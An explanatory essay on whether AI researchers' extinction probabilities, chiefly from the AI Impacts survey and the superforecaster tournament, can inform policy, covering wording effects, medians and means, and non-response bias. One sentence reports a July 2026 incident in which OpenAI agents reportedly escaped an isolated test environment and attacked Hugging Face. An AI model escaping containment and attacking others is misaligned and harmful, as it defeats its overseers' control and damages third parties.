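# Whether machine learning researchers' AI extinction probabilities are reliable enough to inform policy

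## The numbers in dispute and what "reliable" means

An AI extinction probability is the chance a person gives that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Researchers, company employees and forecasters have given widely differing numbers. Many come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. Its question covers a broader outcome than extinction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the typical researcher answered 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024, though AI Impacts published the later round only in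 September 2026.

Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, gave a far lower number. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, their median for extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Some of the gap may come from the questions, since the tournament set a date, while the survey's main question has none and includes disempowerment. But the questions can't explain all of it, because AI experts in the same tournament gave a median of 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss both the survey and the tournament in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, and conclude that governments should not base policy on either.

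*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. It adds that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* presented Hubinger's figure alongside a Senate bill to ban superintelligent AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules, so legislators now see these estimates together with concrete proposals to act on them.

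### The basic terms

A subjective probability is a number that expresses how strongly someone believes something, whether or not it comes from data or a model. A commuter who says "I'm 80% sure I'll make the 8:15" may have counted her past mornings or may just have a feeling about the traffic, and the number looks the same either way. Hubinger's figure is also a subjective probability. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that he gave it as his personal view, not as an estimate by Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, told the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", but added that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A person can hold a belief of a certain strength without having any method for arriving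 at it, but a listener then has only the speaker's judgement to go on.

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new event. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of car insurance. To price a policy, an insurer can look at accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrow the class to drivers of the same age with the same type of car. Narrowing the class makes the past cases more similar to the new customer but leaves fewer of them. No rule determines where to stop, so even for car accidents the analyst has to use judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the resulting estimate might vary by about 20% between datasets, which an insurer can tolerate.

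Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on about ten of them, her forecasts at that level are well calibrated. One wet day would tell us almost nothing about her calibration, because it is a property of a long run of forecasts. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

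The median of a set of answers is the middle one when they are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five colleagues travel to work for 10, 15, 20, 25 and 130 minutes, the median is 20 minutes, but the one long commute raises the mean to 40. Extinction probabilities are skewed in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023, so two newspapers could correctly report "5%" and "16%" from the same answers. Neither figure shows the spread of the answers, which is large. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile of the December 2024 answers was 1% and the 75th was 25%, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

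The term superforecaster comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasting for twenty years and helped to organise the XPT. Superforecasters earned their standing by repeatedly outperforming other forecasters, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within months or a few years. Many also train in combining information from different sources and in resisting common psychological biases. Luck is a poor explanation for repeated success, so their record is evidence of skill at questions like those. Whether that skill carries over to a question about human extinction by 2100 is one of the main points in dispute.

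### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who argue over these numbers use "reliable" to mean at least four different things, so a defender can easily answer a complaint about one with evidence about another.

In one sense, an answer is reliable if it is consistent, meaning that the same person gives about the same number when asked again next month or in slightly different words. Psychologists who design questionnaires normally use "reliability" this way. Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, gives some evidence of consistency in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods: four versions of the question produced similar results in 2023, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. (A stricter test would put the same question to the same people twice.) Stable answers suggest that respondents hold an opinion and aren't picking a number at random, but they don't show whether that opinion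 is well founded.

A sample can also be more or less representative of the field, depending on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked their audience a close adaptation of the ESPAI question. The median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives self-selection as a likely reason, since people who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample. It also lists other possible reasons: the audience chose between bands instead of writing a number, the question included the extra word "unimpeded" in brackets, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two polls. The tenfold difference therefore doesn't measure self-selection alone, but it is still a reason to check who was surveyed before relying on a percentage.

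Most readers who ask whether a number is reliable want to know whether it is accurate, or close to the truth. Human extinction through AI can happen only once, and neither its happening nor its not happening would prove that 10% had been the wrong number. The estimate can still be judged by whether it is near the figure that the available evidence supports, or by whether the person who gave it has a forecasting method that is well calibrated over many questions. The survey team claims very little accuracy for the predictions it collects, which puts it closer to its critics than the headlines suggest. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* quotes the team's statement about the 2023 round that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", though the team added that they can supply one important piece of the puzzle.

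The fourth property is adequacy for a decision, which depends on the decision as much as on the number. Let *p* be the extinction probability, *r* the fraction of the risk that a policy would remove, *L* the loss if the worst happens and *c* the cost of the policy. Comparing expected costs and benefits, the policy is worth having when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/(*rL*). To use invented values, if the policy costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk, and the loss is 10,000 units, the threshold is 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the researchers' 10% are both above it, so their 26-fold disagreement makes no difference to the choice. If the same policy costs 20 units, the threshold rises to 2%. The policy is then worth having on the researchers' estimate but not on the superforecasters', and the government has to decide whom to believe.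 A reader who commented on Hanania's article wrote that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, and he is right wherever the threshold is well below 2%. However, using the formula also requires values for *r* and *L*, which may be as hard to estimate as *p*.

An answer can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is consistent but inaccurate. Its owner can still use it to see whether a diet is working, but not to check a suitcase against an airline's weight limit.

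Extinction probabilities can agree without being accurate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the ESPAI question to 241 language models from 33 developers and averaged five runs for each. The result, 10%, matches the researchers' median of December 2024. But Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements, because they probably echo training data that includes published polls of experts. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence of accuracy. Estimates can also be inconsistent but still good enough for a decision. A researcher who says 5% in March and 10% in April is inconsistent, but if the decision threshold is 0.1%, the change does no harm unless the true figure is far below both answers.

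### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction probabilities are "far too unreliable to be useful for policy, and in fact highly misleading". They see only three ways to justify such a number to a sceptic, and they think all three fail. A forecaster could count similar past cases, but they think no past case is similar enough. A forecaster could derive the number from a trustworthy theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but they say nobody has such a theory for technological progress and the politics around it. Or a forecaster could offer a subjective probability and ask for trust based on past accuracy, but they think no record on ordinary questions shows skill at this one. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that it cannot give one by citing a number with none of these justifications.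 They therefore want policymakers to ignore surveys that merely combine researchers' answers. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they allow that their case against AI extinction forecasts, which they call empirical, could in theory weaken in future. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on capability tests or effects on the economy, because these events happen often enough for a forecaster to build up a record.

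Of the four properties, this claim is about adequacy, and it rests mostly on doubts about accuracy. It has little to do with consistency. Even if every invited researcher replied and gave the same answer each year, Narayanan and Kapoor would still want to know where the answer came from.

They also require that the forecaster can explain the number and that the government can pass the explanation on, which none of the four properties covers. Their example is a restriction on the open release of AI models, which would burden identifiable people and companies, who could reasonably ask why they should accept it. An accurate number could fail this requirement if it came from an expert with superb intuition who could not explain his reasons. Much of the disagreement over the essay depends on how far one accepts the requirement. Someone who thinks a government may act on expert judgement in an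 emergency, even when the experts cannot fully explain themselves, will find the lack of a derivation less damaging than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

Others have described the thesis in stronger terms than the essay supports. The notes to Tech Policy Podcast's *AI Snake Oil*, an episode with Kapoor as the guest, list "the incoherence of precise p(doom) predictions" as a topic, where "p(doom)" is slang for an extinction probability. Calling the predictions incoherent implies that the very idea of such a number is faulty, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the number has too little basis. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, attributes to them the view that forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events should not inform policy unless the system in question is purely physical. That view would also rule out forecasts of wars and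 financial crises. Narayanan and Kapoor do write in a heading that nobody can measure forecasting skill for "unique or rare events", which gives this reading some support. But in the text they call measuring forecasting skill invaluable for geopolitical events, and they describe the lack of a reference class for AI extinction as a matter of degree. They place coin tosses, car accidents, political upheavals and AI extinction on a scale of decreasing similarity to past cases, and they hold that AI extinction is too far along it for a government to give a number any weight.

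## How the researcher survey produces its numbers

The researchers' 5% and 10% figures come from an online questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes. Respondents enter a percentage without having to build a model first, and according to AI Impacts, only a random subset of them get open questions that let them explain their answers. AI Impacts determines what the published figures describe by deciding who receives the questionnaire, which version of each question a respondent sees and how to combine the answers.

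### Who receives an invitation

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022, these were the conferences Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023, it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. A specialist in image compression with one ICML paper is as eligible as someone who studies catastrophic risk. The respondents know the technology well, but Grace and colleagues write that, as far as they know, these researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting.

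Where Grace and colleagues checked, the NeurIPS and ICML authors held very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample. This eases the concern that the larger pool made the 2023 answers hard to compare with earlier ones.

For the 2023 round, the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 addresses failed, which left 18,459 working ones. The team received 2,778 responses from these, or 15%.

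The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. If it had announced questions about human extinction, people who worry about extinction might have been more eager to take part, and their answers would have raised the survey's extinction estimates. The email linked to earlier rounds of the survey, where recipients could have found out more, but AI Impacts doubts that many did because the linked pages don't give extinction much prominence.

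The team also tried to get replies from people with no particular interest in the topic. In a pilot, it offered $50 or an equivalent charitable donation to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Reminders seem to help too. In 2022 the response rate rose from 8% to 9% early on to about 17% after several reminders. Most recipients still never reply, and their opinions may differ from those of people who do.

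### How respondents reach the extinction question

The full questionnaire is too long for one person, so each respondent sees a random selection of the questions. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Because the selection is random, groups that see different versions of a question should contain roughly the same mix of opinions. If their answers differ, the cause is either the wording or chance.

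Random selection also explains why some questions have few answers. In 2022, 738 people took part, but the team showed the general question about extinction to only some of them, and 149 answered it. AI Impacts counted refusals in 2023 and found that 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it.

The survey covers other topics before it raises human extinction. Half of the respondents first rate everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality. Everyone then answers a question about the overall effect of advanced AI, with extinction mentioned as an example. At the end of the survey, each respondent gets one of three more specific questions about extinction. The team tested new questions on AI researchers and students. For the 2023 round, it also registered its analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method after seeing which one gives the most striking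 result.

Before calculating anything, Grace and colleagues removed answers that weren't numbers unless the meaning was clear. They changed "10%" to 10, for instance, and "<20" to 20, which is the top of the range the respondent gave. A handful of such answers would barely change the median of more than a thousand answers.

### The four questions

For the question about overall effects, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example, so a respondent could also include a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The answer is also conditional on the machines existing. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that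 they will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, should enter 10%, even though the overall chance of reaching that outcome this way is only 5% by her estimates.

The other three questions do not include this assumption, and they limit the outcome to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. They differ in what causes it and when:

- The general question is about "future AI advances" as the cause. It covers a system that escapes human control, a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, and a war that starts because of AI. It has no deadline, so a catastrophe in the year 3000 counts.
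- The loss-of-control question narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". It leaves out the terrorist's virus if the AI did exactly what the terrorist wanted. This makes it the only version that isolates the danger of AI acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it.
- The hundred-year question allows any AI cause again but adds "within the next 100 years", so it leaves out everything later.

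The hundred-year question comes closest to the XPT's question about extinction by 2100. In 2023 its median answer was 5% and its mean was 14.4%. The general question, which has no deadline, had the same median and a mean of 16.2%. Adding a deadline therefore made little difference to researchers' answers, which suggests that the lack of one in the general question explains little of their disagreement with the superforecasters.

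The word "disempowerment" may matter more. AI Impacts included it to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity's story, even if some people survived, so the answers don't show how much of a respondent's 10% is for literal extinction. One researcher might mean 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, and another might mean the reverse. AI Impacts sees some signs that the share for literal extinction is low, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments. A headline about "a 10% chance of extinction" may therefore overstate the probability the typical researcher would give to everyone dying.

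Grace and colleagues tried to infer from the 2023 results what respondents meant by "extremely bad". The median for that question was close to the medians for the other three, so they suggest that most respondents had extinction or disempowerment in mind rather than something milder. The means fit this reading less well. The mean was 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2% for the general question, even though "extremely bad" covers more kinds of disaster.

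### Results of the four rounds

The lead researcher describes the 2022 questionnaire as close to the 2016 one, apart from a couple of additions (Grace, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 2022). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones. Most of the survey can therefore be compared across years, but most of the extinction questions are newer. The 2016 survey included only one of them, about "extremely bad" outcomes. Results for the general and loss-of-control questions start in 2022, and results for the hundred-year question start in 2023.

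AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of respondents for 2024. The other 2024 figures in the table come from press reports by Portfolio and the Czech technology site SMARTmania (*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Both give a median of 10%, a mean of about 18% and 1,489 answers.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
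|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | Extremely bad | – | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | Extremely bad | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | | | General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| | | | Loss of control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| | | | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| | | | Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
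| | | | Hundred years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | General | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| | | | Three extinction questions combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The team then removed 472 replies, nearly a quarter of the total, from people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580.

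The 2023 ranges of 41–50% are partly deduced from the medians. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the question. The 38% is for the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, and the preprint gives a range of 41.2% to 51.4% for the other three. Of those three, the loss-of-control question had a median of 10% and the other two had medians of 5%. A median of 5% means that no more than half of the answers were 10% or higher, so the 51.4% must be for the loss-of-control question, and the other two shares must lie between 41.2% and 50%.

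The table also shows that conclusions can depend on which question is used. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period the mean for the general question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. A journalist could have used the survey to report either that researchers were becoming less worried or that nothing had changed. The loss-of-control question also has a higher median than the general one, although the general question includes every disaster that the loss-of-control question covers. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the wording evidently had some effect.

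### Why the median doubled and the mean barely moved

Suppose nine researchers answer the general question with 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 75%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16%, similar to the median and mean of the real answers from 2023. More than half of the sum of the answers comes from the one person who said 75%. If she changed her answer to 30%, the mean would drop to 11% and the median would stay at 5%.

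Now suppose she keeps her 75% and only the middle one of the nine researchers changes his estimate, from 5% to 10%. The median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises only from 16% to about 16.6%.

Something similar probably happened between 2023 and 2024. The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean only rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more also changed little. It was between 44% and 48% in 2023, combining the three extinction questions, and 51% in 2024. That shift of three to seven percentage points was enough to double the median, presumably because people like round numbers and few choose 7% or 8%. It would therefore be misleading to say that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

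Chance could also explain part of the change. The standard error of a mean, which indicates how much it is likely to vary between random samples, is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. For the general question in 2023, the standard deviation was 23 percentage points and there were 1,321 answers, so the standard error was about 0.6 points. In 2022, with only 149 answers, it was about 1.8 points. In 2024, the general question probably received about half of the combined 1,489 answers, as it did in 2023. If those answers varied as much as before, the increase of 2.1 points is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out.

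If AI Impacts collected another ten thousand guesses, the standard error would shrink, but the guesses would be no better informed.

### How widely researchers disagree

The 2023 answers to the general question ran from 0% to 100%, as Kauk notes. A few eccentric answers don't explain all of this spread, because the quartiles Hanania gives for December 2024 are 1% and 25%. These fit Portfolio's report that 26% of respondents gave 25% or more. Another quarter gave 1% or less, which puts them closer to the superforecasters' median of 0.38% than to the median of their own field. A government that says it follows "the researchers" has to explain why it prefers the middle of this range to either side.

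A researcher who gives a 10% chance of disaster may still be optimistic about the technology. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Many respondents who gave a high chance of disaster also gave a high chance of an extremely good future.

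The percentages also don't measure what researchers worry about most. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 83% thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. That result doesn't contradict the 10% median, because a researcher can think there is a real chance of a disaster and still worry more about other things.

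### The age of the answers and the missing laboratory staff

The respondents to the latest round answered in December 2024, before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 were released. They also hadn't seen the incident of July 2026 in which, SMARTmania reports, AI agents belonging to OpenAI got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Researchers wouldn't necessarily give higher numbers today, because rapid progress has changed their expectations of AI before without changing their estimates of the danger. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, but their median answer to the general extinction question stayed at 5%.

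The sample also probably contains too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks so too, because these companies now publish less at the six venues where the team finds names. This matters because these companies' employees may know about systems that outsiders haven't seen. However, they may also have financial reasons to play down the danger, or may have joined because they were already worried about it.

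Some AI laboratory staff have given numbers in public. SMARTmania reports that the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews don't show whether a representative sample of laboratory staff would raise or lower the researchers' median.

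## How far the answers depend on wording, number format and who replies

Researchers with a settled view of the danger should give about the same number when AI Impacts rephrases a question or asks for odds instead of a percentage. If the published medians describe the whole field, the 85% of invited researchers who didn't respond in 2023 should think roughly like the 15% who did. Critics dispute that the answers are consistent and that the respondents are representative, and AI Impacts has replied to most of their objections.

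### Why a narrower disaster got a higher number

In 2023 the median was 10% for the loss-of-control question but 5% for the general one, although the general question covers every disaster that follows from a loss of control. Different people answered the two questions, 1,321 the general one and 661 the one about control, so the medians don't show that any individual gave inconsistent answers.

The medians also exaggerate the conflict. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of the people who answered the general question gave 10% or more, compared with 51% of those asked about loss of control. As with the change between 2023 and 2024, a gap of about four percentage points was enough to double the median, because few people choose a number between 5% and 10%. The standard error of the gap is about 2.4 points, so two groups of this size drawn at random from the same population would differ by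 four points or more about one time in ten.

On the hundred-year question, 41% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. That share is six points lower than on the general question, although the median was 5% for both. Comparing only the medians therefore misses the larger difference and exaggerates the smaller one.

But chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The mean was 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for the general question. If the answers to both questions varied by about the same amount, that difference is nearly three times its standard error. The means were also in the same order in 2022. One possible cause is that a specific story is easier to picture than a broad category. A homeowner asked about "water damage from a burst pipe" may give a higher probability than a neighbour asked about "damage to the house", even though the second includes the first.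 The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied a closely related mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a combination of two events as more likely than one of the events alone. Grace and colleagues cite their paper in the preprint of the 2023 results.

This is a problem for one argument in the survey's defence. AI Impacts treats 5% as a minimum, because people who see at least a 5% chance of disaster within a hundred years should see at least a 5% chance of disaster at any time. By the same logic, the 10% answer for loss of control implies at least a 10% chance of an AI disaster of any kind. Yet the people who answered the general question gave 5%. The results support the claim that the typical researcher answers about 5% or 10%, but respondents don't follow the logic that would make either figure a minimum.

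Another reader of the announcement guessed that many people write 5% when they mean "small chance, don't know". If so, answers to the different questions agree partly because there are few round numbers at the bottom of the scale. A person who would say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" to all four questions would probably write 5% each time, and we would learn little from her consistency about how likely she thinks the disaster is.

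### The gap between every task and every job

Wording had a much larger effect on the researchers' forecasts of when machines will overtake people. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, but gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. The gap between the two dates was 56 years, down from 69 in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116.

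Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before respondents estimate when all occupations will be automated, they estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job they expect to take a century to automate is likely to give a late date for all jobs.

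The team also asked half the respondents for the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. People asked for years put the 50% point for machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

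*is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs that the experts aren't thinking carefully. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such wording effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers about tasks and jobs and showing the range of responses. That would stop journalists from choosing whichever date suits their story, but the combined date would average two forecasts whose disagreement nobody has explained.

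The extinction answers changed much less with the wording. In 2023 the share of respondents who gave at least 10% varied only between 38% and 51% across the four questions. But the same people's answers about dates depended on how the questions were asked, despite their familiarity with AI, so it would be risky to assume that their extinction answers would stay as stable in a format that AI Impacts hasn't tried.

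### What counts as disempowerment

Three of the four questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and even specialists disagree about what counts as disempowerment. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". One attendee said he would put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which he thought might not be bad in itself. Another would not call people disempowered as long as their considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

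Researchers who have never studied the subject presumably read the phrase in at least as many ways. AI Impacts accepts that this is a serious limitation, and adds that the word "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does. One respondent might be thinking of an engineered virus and another of governments gradually handing their decisions to machines, and both could answer 10%. These dangers call for different laws, and a legislator can't learn from the survey how much of the 10% belongs to each.

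### Odds instead of percentages

The most striking evidence against extinction percentages comes from members of the public. Alongside the XPT, Ezra Karger and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. In the usual percentage format, the median estimate of existential risk was 5%. Other respondents first read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1-in-X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

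The effect on researchers could be far smaller than this and still matter. The cheap policy in the earlier example was worth having if the extinction probability was above 0.1%. If the percentage format had made the researchers' 5% a hundred times too high, the true figure would be 0.05%, and the policy would not be worth having.

The experiment changed the examples and the number format together, so it can't show which one lowered the answers. Readers disagreed about this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). One attributed the lower answers to the odds format. He argued that people mostly see odds used for lotteries and other unlikely events, and percentages used for elections and other events that could easily happen or not. A 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction feels high to him, while the equivalent 0.1% feels low. Another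 reader expected the rare examples to matter more. He suggested an experiment in which one group sees rare events as percentages and another sees common events as odds, such as a 1-in-2 chance of tails.

An employee of the institute wrote in the same discussion that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the result would still transform the debate if the odds format lowered the experts' numbers by four orders of magnitude instead of six.

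Katja Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the researchers mean something far below 5%. A person whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and she finds it hard to believe that all of them meant tiny fractions of a percent. She knows of only one experiment that has found the effect, and says that nobody has shown that the odds format gives better answers. Finally, researchers who have thought a lot about the social impact of advanced AI give answers similar to or somewhat higher than other researchers'. Their answers should be lower if careful thought about rare events brought the numbers down.

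Her argument about whole numbers counts against rounding as an explanation, but not against the explanation that percentages bring to mind events with a moderate chance. Someone who vaguely thinks extinction is unlikely and looks for a place on a scale from 0 to 100 can easily arrive at 5% without ever considering 0.0001%. The evidence from researchers who have thought more about the subject is also mixed, since some of them presumably did so because it already worried them. Her best reply is the large number of high answers. In 2024 about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more, and a person who writes 25% is unlikely to mean "one in millions". AI Impacts could settle much of the question by giving the odds format to a random tenth of the researchers in its next round.

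### Researchers who declined or had regrets

After the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them presupposed the danger, and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. But only one of the four extinction questions includes that assumption, and the medians for the other three were at least as high as the median for that one.

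Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions include no explanation of how AI would cause human extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspects that the people who reply are often junior researchers with less email or people who are keen to be heard. She may be right about who replies, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also criticised the team for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences.

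Other critics mentioned that some of AI Impacts' funders support effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. AI Impacts replies that it can easily find funding for this kind of work and has little reason to please anyone, and that it pays much of the money to respondents in order to reduce bias. The funding is a reason to check the method, but it doesn't show whether the results are wrong, or in which direction.

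AI Impacts' main defence is that the invitation doesn't mention extinction, so most people can't have decided whether to take part based on their views about it. About 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, but they can see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried people, and another 5% of the least worried skipped the later extinction question, the medians would still be 5%. The defence is weaker for 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey.

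Some people will have recognised the survey despite the vague wording. Dietterich evidently knew its subject, because he compared it with "previous years". But the team's reputation may not have affected participation much. In 2022 Grace tried to get more replies by sending invitations with different logos and affiliations, including Oxford University, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and none. The response rates were similar, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

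The most useful check uses a question about how much respondents had already thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the highest option, which describes the subject as a particular interest. Even if all of them gave at least 5% for an extremely bad outcome, excluding them would only lower the share of respondents who did so from 58% to 53%, so the median would stay at 5%. AI Impacts also found a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment among people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", which at most meant that it had come up in conversation a few times.

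This makes it very unlikely that a group of committed activists produced the 5%. But it also means that people who had hardly considered the question gave the same typical answer as everyone else. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who defended the survey in the discussion under AI Impacts' announcement, believed this lack of prior thought complicates the results much more than non-response does. In his view, the survey mainly shows that typical machine learning researchers haven't thought very seriously about the effects of AI but find a range of bad outcomes plausible when asked.

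### How much bias would change the result

Christiano also tried to estimate non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from people who don't. Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least 10%, and he asked what would follow if researchers this worried were three times as likely to reply as the others. In a field of 1,000 researchers, 180 of them worried, reply rates of 30% among the worried and 10% among the rest would produce 54 worried answers and 82 others. The response rate would be 14%, close to the real one, and 40% of the answers would come from worried researchers, although they make up only 18% of the field.

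If *s* is the share of respondents who hold an opinion, and people who hold it are *k* times as likely to reply as people who don't, the share in the whole field is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). The table applies this formula to Christiano's 40% and to the 58% who gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in 2023.

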